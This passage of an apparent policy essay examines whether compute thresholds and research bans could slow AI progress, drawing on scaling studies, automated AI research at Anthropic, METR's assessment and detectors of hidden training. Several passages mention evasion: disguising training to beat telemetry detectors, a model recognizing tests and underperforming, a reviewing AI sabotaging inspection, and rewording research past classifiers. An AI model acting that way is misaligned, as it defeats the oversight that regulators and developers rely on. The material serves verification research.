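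Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. In the revised paper, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 485 to 35,860. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. But Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much depends on scale. They assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each fragment. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a newsletter article from August 2026, two other studies found gains of 7 and 20 that kept growing with compute.

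### Recognizing a good idea before it pays

Josephson concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The record contradicts his claim about development. The transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can complete in about six hours. The modern versions probably benefited from larger experiments, but the inventors had enough evidence to publish without them. A hidden program would need small tests that predict a large gain, but most of the gain could appear later.

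The LSTM comparison is itself a test of this kind. A few researchers with eight old chips could see that the transformer was ahead and that its lead was growing. A small team could have predicted most of the gain if those curves hold at larger sizes, but the 91% figure no longer holds if they don't. This uncertainty matters less for choosing a method than for predicting how much it will help, since even the low estimate of 485 would justify the switch.

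Gundlach and colleagues worry more about methods that make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because researchers tend to drop an idea that fails its first test. The three famous advances all passed their first tests, but an innovation with a very large effect is easier to notice early than an average one.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve, has argued that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading company, and that tests of that size probably do give enough signal. If so, developers can get useful results from runs that inspection could miss. At 30% of peak speed, a hundred H100s running for a month perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold.

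### Extending a trend from small runs to large ones

Developers predict how a new method will perform at large scale by using a "ladder" of smaller runs. They train the old and new methods at several sizes, such as 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and adjust the learning rate and other settings at each size to keep the comparison fair. They then fit a curve to each method's results and extend both curves to the size they intend to build. If the new method performs worse at every size tested but the gap is shrinking, the curves show roughly the size at which it will overtake the old one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

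How accurately small runs predict the loss of larger models depends on the formula used. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which the effects of model size and data interact. On one set of runs, the interacting formula predicted the loss of larger models with an average error of 0.70%, against 5.17% for the Chinchilla formula. On another set, the errors were 2.31% and 2.46%, respectively.

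Loss changes slowly with compute, so an error of a few percent in the loss can mean a large error in the compute. By the Chinchilla formula, a run of about 10^23 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.0, and the floor is 1.69. At that point, an error of 0.70% in the loss corresponds to an error of about a third in the compute, and an error of 5.17% corresponds to a factor of six or more. Part of the error would be common to both methods and cancel in a comparison. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that most of the gains companies find are small, around 1.2x. A ladder could easily miss a gain of that size.

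The Kaplan rule, a trend fitted to small runs, was wrong. Developers followed it for about two years and built models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. At 10^20 FLOP the mistake had almost no effect, so it was hard to detect in small runs. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP.

Rankings can reverse between models much closer in size. When text is scarce, developers train on the same text repeatedly and must choose how many times. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that 36 repetitions beat 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by a clear margin of 0.139. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed this reversal, because the ranking itself changed between the two sizes.

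A ladder of experiments can also fall short of the full run on measures other than total compute. The longest small runs in *ArchSpace* used 10 to 14 tokens per parameter, while the full pretraining would use 130 to 160. The researchers therefore planned to tune the learning rate and batch size again at the larger scale.

Experiments at university scale may not show the differences between network designs at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, a small addition to the transformer. In small comparisons, random variation between runs could hide their benefit, which became visible as the models grew. Yet after ordinary pretraining, even models with 8 billion parameters scored close to chance on the reasoning tests, so scale alone did not bring out every difference. The researchers got clearer results by putting examples of a skill into the training data from the start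 and testing the skill on new cases. This let them measure differences in models of under 100 million parameters. Better tests of this sort would help a program with few chips, but they measure how easily a network learns a skill and can't show how a large model trained on ordinary text will perform.

### How Google's researchers choose what to scale up

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described a similar process in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, a February 2025 interview with Patel. Researchers try many ideas at small scale, take the promising ones to medium scale and then to larger experiments, and put those that still work into the next model. Dean thought it very helpful to have a problem at a thousandth of full scale on which to vet 100,000 ideas.

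For a final run of 10^26 FLOP, each of those tests would take 10^23. That is far below the legal thresholds, though MIRI's draft treaty would monitor a run of that size. All 100,000 tests would take 10^28 FLOP, as much as a hundred final runs, and would occupy about a million H100s for a year. A smaller program could test 1,000 ideas in a year with about 10,000 H100s. Shazeer said that even a brilliant researcher's surest idea has about a 2% chance of working. At that rate, the smaller program would produce about 20 successes. His figure was offhand, but such a low success rate helps explain why the total compute for experiments is hard to reduce even when each one is small.

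He also told Patel that experiments at the largest scale don't speed up. Each is a single attempt, and a group of experts then tries to work out why it succeeded or failed. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI). Long runs on many chips can also fail in ways that small tests don't reveal. The parameter updates may suddenly become huge, or the model may exhaust the chips' memory. A hidden program would take a considerable risk by going straight from 10^22 FLOP to its final run. Its developers would probably want at least one test in between, which would give rivals another chance to notice.

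### What a cap on run size would save

A scale-dependent innovation helps only in large runs, so a cap on run size also limits the gains from it. Using results from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did. If compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. At that slower rate, a tenfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability takes about three and a half years instead of two.

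Forethought concludes that a hard cap on run size would work better than MIRI's arithmetic implies, and that the case for also banning research is weaker. If training runs keep growing, however, a ban on research is less likely to work, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes more obvious with size and somebody would find the method. Even a badly built transformer, for example, would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold.

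Experiments at a fixed small size support the same conclusion. Patel and a co-author trained small models for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, roughly half the threefold rate that most policy papers assume. At 1.57 times a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance takes five years to fall tenfold.

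These figures come from runs far smaller than any proposed cap, and progress at 10^24 FLOP might be faster. Much of the gain from data came from filtering out poor text, which may matter less for large models because they can absorb more poor text. Filtering would then help a small project more than a large one, but the benefit would still be limited because the public datasets are mostly selections from the same scraped web pages. Dwarkesh Podcast did not test data that developers generate with AI or buy from experts.

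### Reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably depend on scale too. A model must succeed occasionally to have anything to learn from, and several studies have found that small models level off much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI points to work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, as the transformer did in pretraining. But Forethought knows of no study that cleanly measures how the gain changes with compute. Such a study would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after many choices about data and pretraining, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model can apply what it learned to unfamiliar tasks.

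Even if reinforcement learning needs a capable model to work on, a small program can download an open one instead of training its own. The best open models are only some months behind the frontier. As DeepSeek's R1 illustrated, reinforcement learning can take far fewer chips than training the original model. A small program can therefore test new ideas for reinforcement learning on a large model from the beginning.

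## What changes when AI systems do the research

A small research program that downloads an open model can also use it as a researcher. In automated AI research, AI systems propose experiments, write the code, run it and interpret the results with little human labor. The leading companies have partly automated their research, though people still choose which problems to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025.

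### More experiments for each researcher

A researcher who spends two days coding an idea can't spend them on other work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an Anthropic researcher told outside evaluators that people used to skip some experiments for this reason and now try far more of them.

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Still, most of the nine innovations in Barnett's catalog that took a negligible number of FLOP were speed-ups of this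 kind, which is the kind of research that AI systems now do best.

Agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, have also completed an open-ended project. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of them how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $18,000 buys 9,000 chip-hours. At 30% utilization, this is roughly 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European threshold.

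However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents can run many more small tests than people can, but results that don't hold for large models will mislead them too.

AI systems' research judgment is improving more slowly than their coding. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A secret program would therefore still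 want good researchers to direct the agents, but fewer of them.

### Fewer witnesses and more chips

The whistleblower programs and interviews that Baker and colleagues propose work better when more people know about a violation. Suppose each member of a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 287 members, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, there is a 94% chance that somebody reports it that year. With 29 members the chance is 25%, and a project that small could also choose its people more carefully.

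The agents that replace the other 258 people need chips. Anthropic's project used about $22.50 of computing for each hour an agent worked, including the experiments, which is the price of renting about 11 H100s for an hour. At that rate, 1,000 agents working around the clock would use about 11,000 H100s and cost nearly $200 million a year. The chips would draw about 8 megawatts before cooling. Cheaper models would lower these figures, and harder experiments would raise them.

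OpenAI has described plans on a much larger scale. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026.

In a year, the 11,000 chips would perform about 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. A count of training FLOP would include hardly any of them, because an agent's chips do inference when it reasons or writes code, and the small models it trains are discarded. Inspectors who count chips and chip-hours at a declared site would notice the activity, but the developer could describe the inference as ordinary service to customers.

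### How far labor can replace computing

When one part of a job speeds up, another part soon limits the pace. Anthropic reports that its staff can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it and have far more ideas than they can pursue. If AI systems took over the reviewing too, the next limit would probably be computing power for experiments. The main dispute about automated research is whether that limit would hold it to a modest speed-up.

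Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for two inputs is:

research effort = (½ × C^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

C is research computing and L is research labor, whether human or AI, each measured as a multiple of its present amount. Weighting each by one half assumes that both matter equally today. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and ten times the labor with the same computing gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times today's effort.

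This table shows the effort, as a multiple of today's, when labor grows and computing stays fixed:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The first column of results varies much less than the last. A company whose researchers work ten times faster might be close to a ceiling or far from one, and it would be hard to tell which from its progress so far.

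The table also leaves out the computing that AI labor needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments, for inference and for training as separate bottlenecks, because a research program needs all three. By Greenblatt's formula, a project with OpenAI's researchers but a hundredth of its chips would work at about an eighth of OpenAI's speed. If agents did all the research at both places, the smaller project would also have a hundredth of the labor, and would work at a hundredth of OpenAI's speed. Full automation would therefore leave a hidden project further behind an open rival. If a treaty had stopped the rival, this gap would matter less, and the hidden project would gain from every improvement in its agents.

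### Why Whitfill and Wu got two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how companies had spent their money. They gathered wages, headcounts, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the two inputs replace each other easily, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. The slope of this equation measures the response:

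ln(research computing ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the frontier model rather than computing as such. They defined the number of these as:

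near-frontier experiments = x × research computing ÷ training computing

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

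The same history supports both answers, depending on how computing is priced. Computing got cheaper and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which suggests they were replacing expensive labor with cheap computing. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

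The data can't show which version is right. No company had published its research computing, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply that research used about nine times as much computing as final runs. An incorrect ratio would not bias the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

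The first estimate is fragile too, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their theory computing eventually limits progress when σ is below 1. In their model, an explosion of progress on a fixed stock of chips is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. Even so, with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's effort, which is too high to reassure anyone who wants computing to slow research.

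For a hidden program, x matters as much as σ. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, which assumes that AI systems are no better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. If they became better, the same chips would support more useful experiments. Later theory has not resolved this question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor could replace human labor and deliberately leaves out limits from experimental and training computing.

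### Davidson's case that the limit binds late

In 2025, Tom Davidson accepted that scarce computing power was a reasonable objection to predictions of a rapid software explosion, but he expected the scarcity to matter only after research had sped up a great deal. He gave labor and computing equal weight because companies were spending heavily on both, which suggested that neither was yet a hard limit.

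Davidson considered an r of −0.4, the row of the table where σ is 0.71 and the ceiling is below 6, but history persuaded him that the true ceiling was higher. Computing for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labor by three or four. If computing and labor replaced each other that poorly, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long before, and companies would have stopped paying for more of the other, but they still wanted both. Davidson concluded that r should be above −0.2, which puts the ceiling above 32.

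He found the objection harder to answer for near-frontier experiments, since companies can't run many more of those than they could a decade ago. He argued that frontier runs had grown faster than the computing available for experiments, so a shortage should already have slowed algorithmic progress. But a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can also spend 100 times as much on experiments. If its experiment budget is half the cost of the model, it can run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale in either case. If companies did that, there was no shortage in the past decade, so the decade can't show whether one would slow algorithmic progress.

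Davidson also acknowledged that some experiments have to run one after another, and that adding researchers can't shorten the wait. He thought such limits were unlikely to matter before research was going ten times faster.

If methods improved ten times as fast as the usual estimate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in 11 weeks instead of about two years, leaving anyone enforcing a compute threshold very little time to respond. Davidson's argument concerns whole companies with frontier-scale computing, though, and a program confined to small runs would gain less from methods that help only at scale.

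### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about current speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's public models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

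The public evidence comes from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained on it about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

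METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A regulator who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would probably have seen nothing unusual in a year when the company's progress doubled. This is good evidence for critics of run-level inspection, but much weaker evidence that a project with few chips could speed up in the same way, because Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year.

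It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain came from AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. Tadepalli objects that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has good reason to buy them more computing for experiments. He estimates that counting this extra computing separately cuts AI's share to less than half.

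Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much labor the doubling would need. Suppose physical compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so that effective compute grows thirtyfold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 900-fold in one year, as much as it normally grows in two. If physical compute still grew only fivefold, better methods would have to supply the other 180-fold, which is about 2.9 years of ordinary algorithmic improvement.

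Labor and experiments both contribute to better methods. If they matter equally and σ is 1, a 2.9-fold gain requires labor to rise by the square of 2.9, or about eight times. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, 12, in informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence. With a σ of 0.71, the same gain would take about 19 times the labor. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of labor would be enough, so either computing limits progress less than that value implies or much of the gain came from extra research computing.

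The figures that could decide this are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

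Earlier forecasts were too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarizes it, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation, rather than extra computing, is a plausible cause.

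In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and included a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

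Anthropic said in its first stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A threshold that a company can meet on expectations gives earlier warning than one that requires observed results, but it also depends on the company's private forecasts, which are among the things Anthropic removed from METR's account.

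### What a slowdown would have to measure

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of AI companies asked the US government for ways to pace automated research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories want an international effort to develop the tools, but the statement does not specify whether to measure the pace of progress, the share of research that AI does, or the computing it uses. It proposes to build on existing work to monitor model releases, but a company can use a model in its research for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR dated Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use them, rather than from their release.

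Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Amodei named AI's growing part in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. The summary in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) describes his aim as slowing the growth of model capabilities, and also mentions METR's finding that his own company had sped up.

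Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It considers verification much harder for AI than for earlier weapons, partly because a training run is easier to conceal than a missile silo. Inspecting training runs would not be enough to verify the slowdown that Amodei wants, because Anthropic's acceleration did not come from larger runs.

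A limit on the growth of capabilities would address his concern directly, but METR's results show how hard it would be to enforce. Suppose an agreement allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the old rate. If the scores supported any figure from 1.1 to 2.9, Anthropic could argue that it was complying while a rival argued that it was cheating. Inspectors would also need to test several models before they could see a trend, and a developer could have a model underperform on the tests.

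If an agreement limited only the computing used for experiments, a developer could run more agents instead. How much that helped would depend on how easily the agents' work could substitute for experimental computing (σ). If the limit also covered the agents' inference, running more agents would leave fewer chips for experiments, so the developer could no longer get around the limit by substituting one for the other. It could still improve its methods so that the same chips ran more agents. Whether more agents then produced much faster progress would depend on how many experiments they needed, which Whitfill and Wu's data were not enough to determine.

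## How research at declared laboratories could be inspected

Inspectors enforcing a ban on particular kinds of research would have to tell forbidden experiments from permitted ones, and somebody would first have to decide which experiments are forbidden. A cap on computing avoids this problem because it applies to everything a laboratory runs.

### What would count as restricted research

The most developed definition is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Its Article VIII covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

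- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs;
- ways of training outside monitored sites, or of staying under the agreement's compute thresholds;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it did not add general abilities. A new international body would divide the listed research into two classes, controlled and banned, and could move the boundary between them as the field changed. Laboratories could continue controlled research if they opened it to monitoring. They would have to stop banned research, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher,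 June 2026), written alone by the draft's first author, Aaron Scher of MIRI, uses "restricted research" for the banned class only and leaves open what belongs in it.

Article VIII of the draft forbids only significant or dramatic improvements, but according to its commentary, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The difference matters because most gains are small, and small gains compound. Ten improvements of 1.2 times each multiply to a gain of 6.2 times. If the ban allowed small improvements, it would slow progress much less than its drafters want, but extending it to them would cover most of the ordinary work in machine learning.

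A method's uses are also hard to predict. AdamW, a rule for updating a model's parameters, helps train both models that read X-rays and models that write essays. Multi-query attention made training slightly worse in small tests but proved useful when large models generated text. Scher accepts that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult.

A ban on new algorithms alone would still let laboratories improve their training data, which may be the larger source of progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's experiments suggest that better data has improved pretraining about three times as much as better model designs. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-written text the training data contains, which models may write it, or what subjects it covers. Inspectors would then need to confirm which data went into a model, and the methods for doing that are not ready.

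A government could instead adopt a cruder rule that licenses a laboratory only to serve existing models and forbids it to train anything. This would be easier to check, because distinguishing training from other work is much simpler than judging whether an experiment is new. But it would also stop harmless training, including some safety research. The choice of inspection tools depends largely on which of these rules inspectors have to enforce.

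### Watching the people and the code

Under the draft's Article IX, a domestic agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tell them which research is prohibited, punish violations, and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Foreign governments would check compliance through interviews, records of where the researchers now work, and auditors from the United States and China placed inside selected organizations. The version of Article IX on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt, would also track the researchers' whereabouts, but its auditors would come from a single international agency. An American laboratory would probably accept that agency's staff more readily than Chinese officials, though the Chinese government might trust the agency's reports less.

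Scher's 2026 paper catalogs 28 ways to verify a ban, of which 17 apply to declared organizations or declared chips. He ranks AI-assisted code review first among the tools for organizations. An AI system would read all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. As in the inspection that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, it would report little more than whether something broke the rules. Even experiments that use little computing need code, so this tool can find research that counting FLOP would miss. It also suits laboratories whose AI systems write code faster than people can read it.

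The review would work only if inspectors could be sure that it covered all the code, every time. They would also need a reviewing system that was skilled enough, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the inspection. I think complete coverage is the harder condition to meet. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in a set of files has learned little unless something else confirms that those files are what the chips ran.

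Resident auditors could supply some of that confirmation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, normally two to a plant. American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are on site. An auditor who works in a laboratory every day can ask who ordered an experiment, sit in on meetings, and notice when a company licensed to run a chatbot hires forty pretraining specialists.

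The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on the technical side. A reactor has written operating limits, and a resident inspector can check gauge readings against them. Experiments have no such limits, and a large laboratory may run thousands of them a week. An auditor would depend on automated tools to decide which experiments to ask about, and would need enough expertise to understand the answers. People with that expertise are scarce, and AI companies pay them very well.

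Laboratories could also be required to register their research plans before starting. Reviewers would see each project's purpose and method and could stop a forbidden one before it produced anything. Registration would mainly catch honest mistakes, since a deliberate violator would leave the project out or describe it falsely. But a project missing from the register would be hard to pass off as an accident. American universities already submit research on human subjects to review boards, and drug companies submit clinical trials to the Food and Drug Administration. Both processes are slow, and Scher would automate most of the review to avoid delays.

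Some cheaper measures would help a little. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no restricted research is under way, modeled on the American law that requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. He expects these statements to be useless against a highly competent violator. Inspectors could also test a laboratory's models for gains that its declared work doesn't explain. But a model may recognize a test and behave differently, and researchers can't yet predict well how much a given change in training should improve a model. An unexplained gain would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

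### Telling training from other work

Inspectors could monitor the chips as well as the staff. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to learn from it, and training affects a chip differently from inference. During inference, such as when answering a question, a model makes one forward pass through its network for each fragment of text. Training adds a backward pass to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

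*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well a program could recognize this difference. The study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. One method that records finer detail adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time.

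The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to data-center hardware, for a total of about 117 chip-hours. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. They fitted a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision rules, to label each recording as training or something else. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognizing 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work as training. When fitted to only eight of the chip types, it still identified undisguised work on the ninth almost perfectly.

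Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari also acted as the violator, disguising training over five rounds using 20 families of methods and improving the detector after each round. To imitate a regulator facing an unfamiliar trick, they tested the detector on each family after fitting it to all the others. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. Against the hardest disguises, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector, it caught between 43% and 87%. This is a considerable advance on the situation *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described in April 2026, when nobody had systematically tested such detectors against deliberate evasion.

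The results assume that the readings are genuine. A laboratory that rents its chips from a cloud company can't easily falsify what the company sees, but a laboratory that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need readings that the owner can't alter, signatures on the data in transit and protection for the monitoring program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely.

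Inspectors could also measure a chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current. From five-second recordings, their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been fitted to. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector fitted to the other three. These detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a real drawback for a project with few chips.

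*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that uses a recording of the chip's current during permitted work as a reference and flags anything that looks different. The monitor doesn't have to be taught what training looks like, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate the violator's tricks. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. However, if the operator runs training while inspectors make the reference recording, the monitor can miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong, so inspectors would have to control that recording closely.

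Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of connected chips that raised them together. Nobody has published a test of this approach at the scale of a data center.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not be enough to enforce a ban on research, because it could show that a chip is training a model but not whether the method is new. Scher acknowledges this, and notes that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way than a plain ban on training.

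### Reading what AI systems write

Some research involves no training, and a power meter cannot distinguish AI systems that plan it or write its code from an ordinary chatbot. Scher therefore proposes that classifiers look for restricted research in the content of all inference at declared sites, including users' prompts, the models' answers and any commands the models issue.

AI companies already scan their models' conversations for forbidden uses such as weapons development, so they could fairly easily add AI research to the list. They would find it hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covers everything. Users or the models could also word the research so that the classifier mislabels it. And because inference needs few chips, the scanning would give confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant chips in the world.

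This tool has become more important since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI systems did not obviously contribute much to superintelligence research through inference alone, which made monitoring easier. They warned that verification would become harder and more expensive the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and an agreement signed now would have to deal with many existing capable models.

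A government could instead let declared chips run only approved models, after tests confirm that these models cannot do restricted research. Scher doubts that current tests could show this. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

### Checking training for unfamiliar methods

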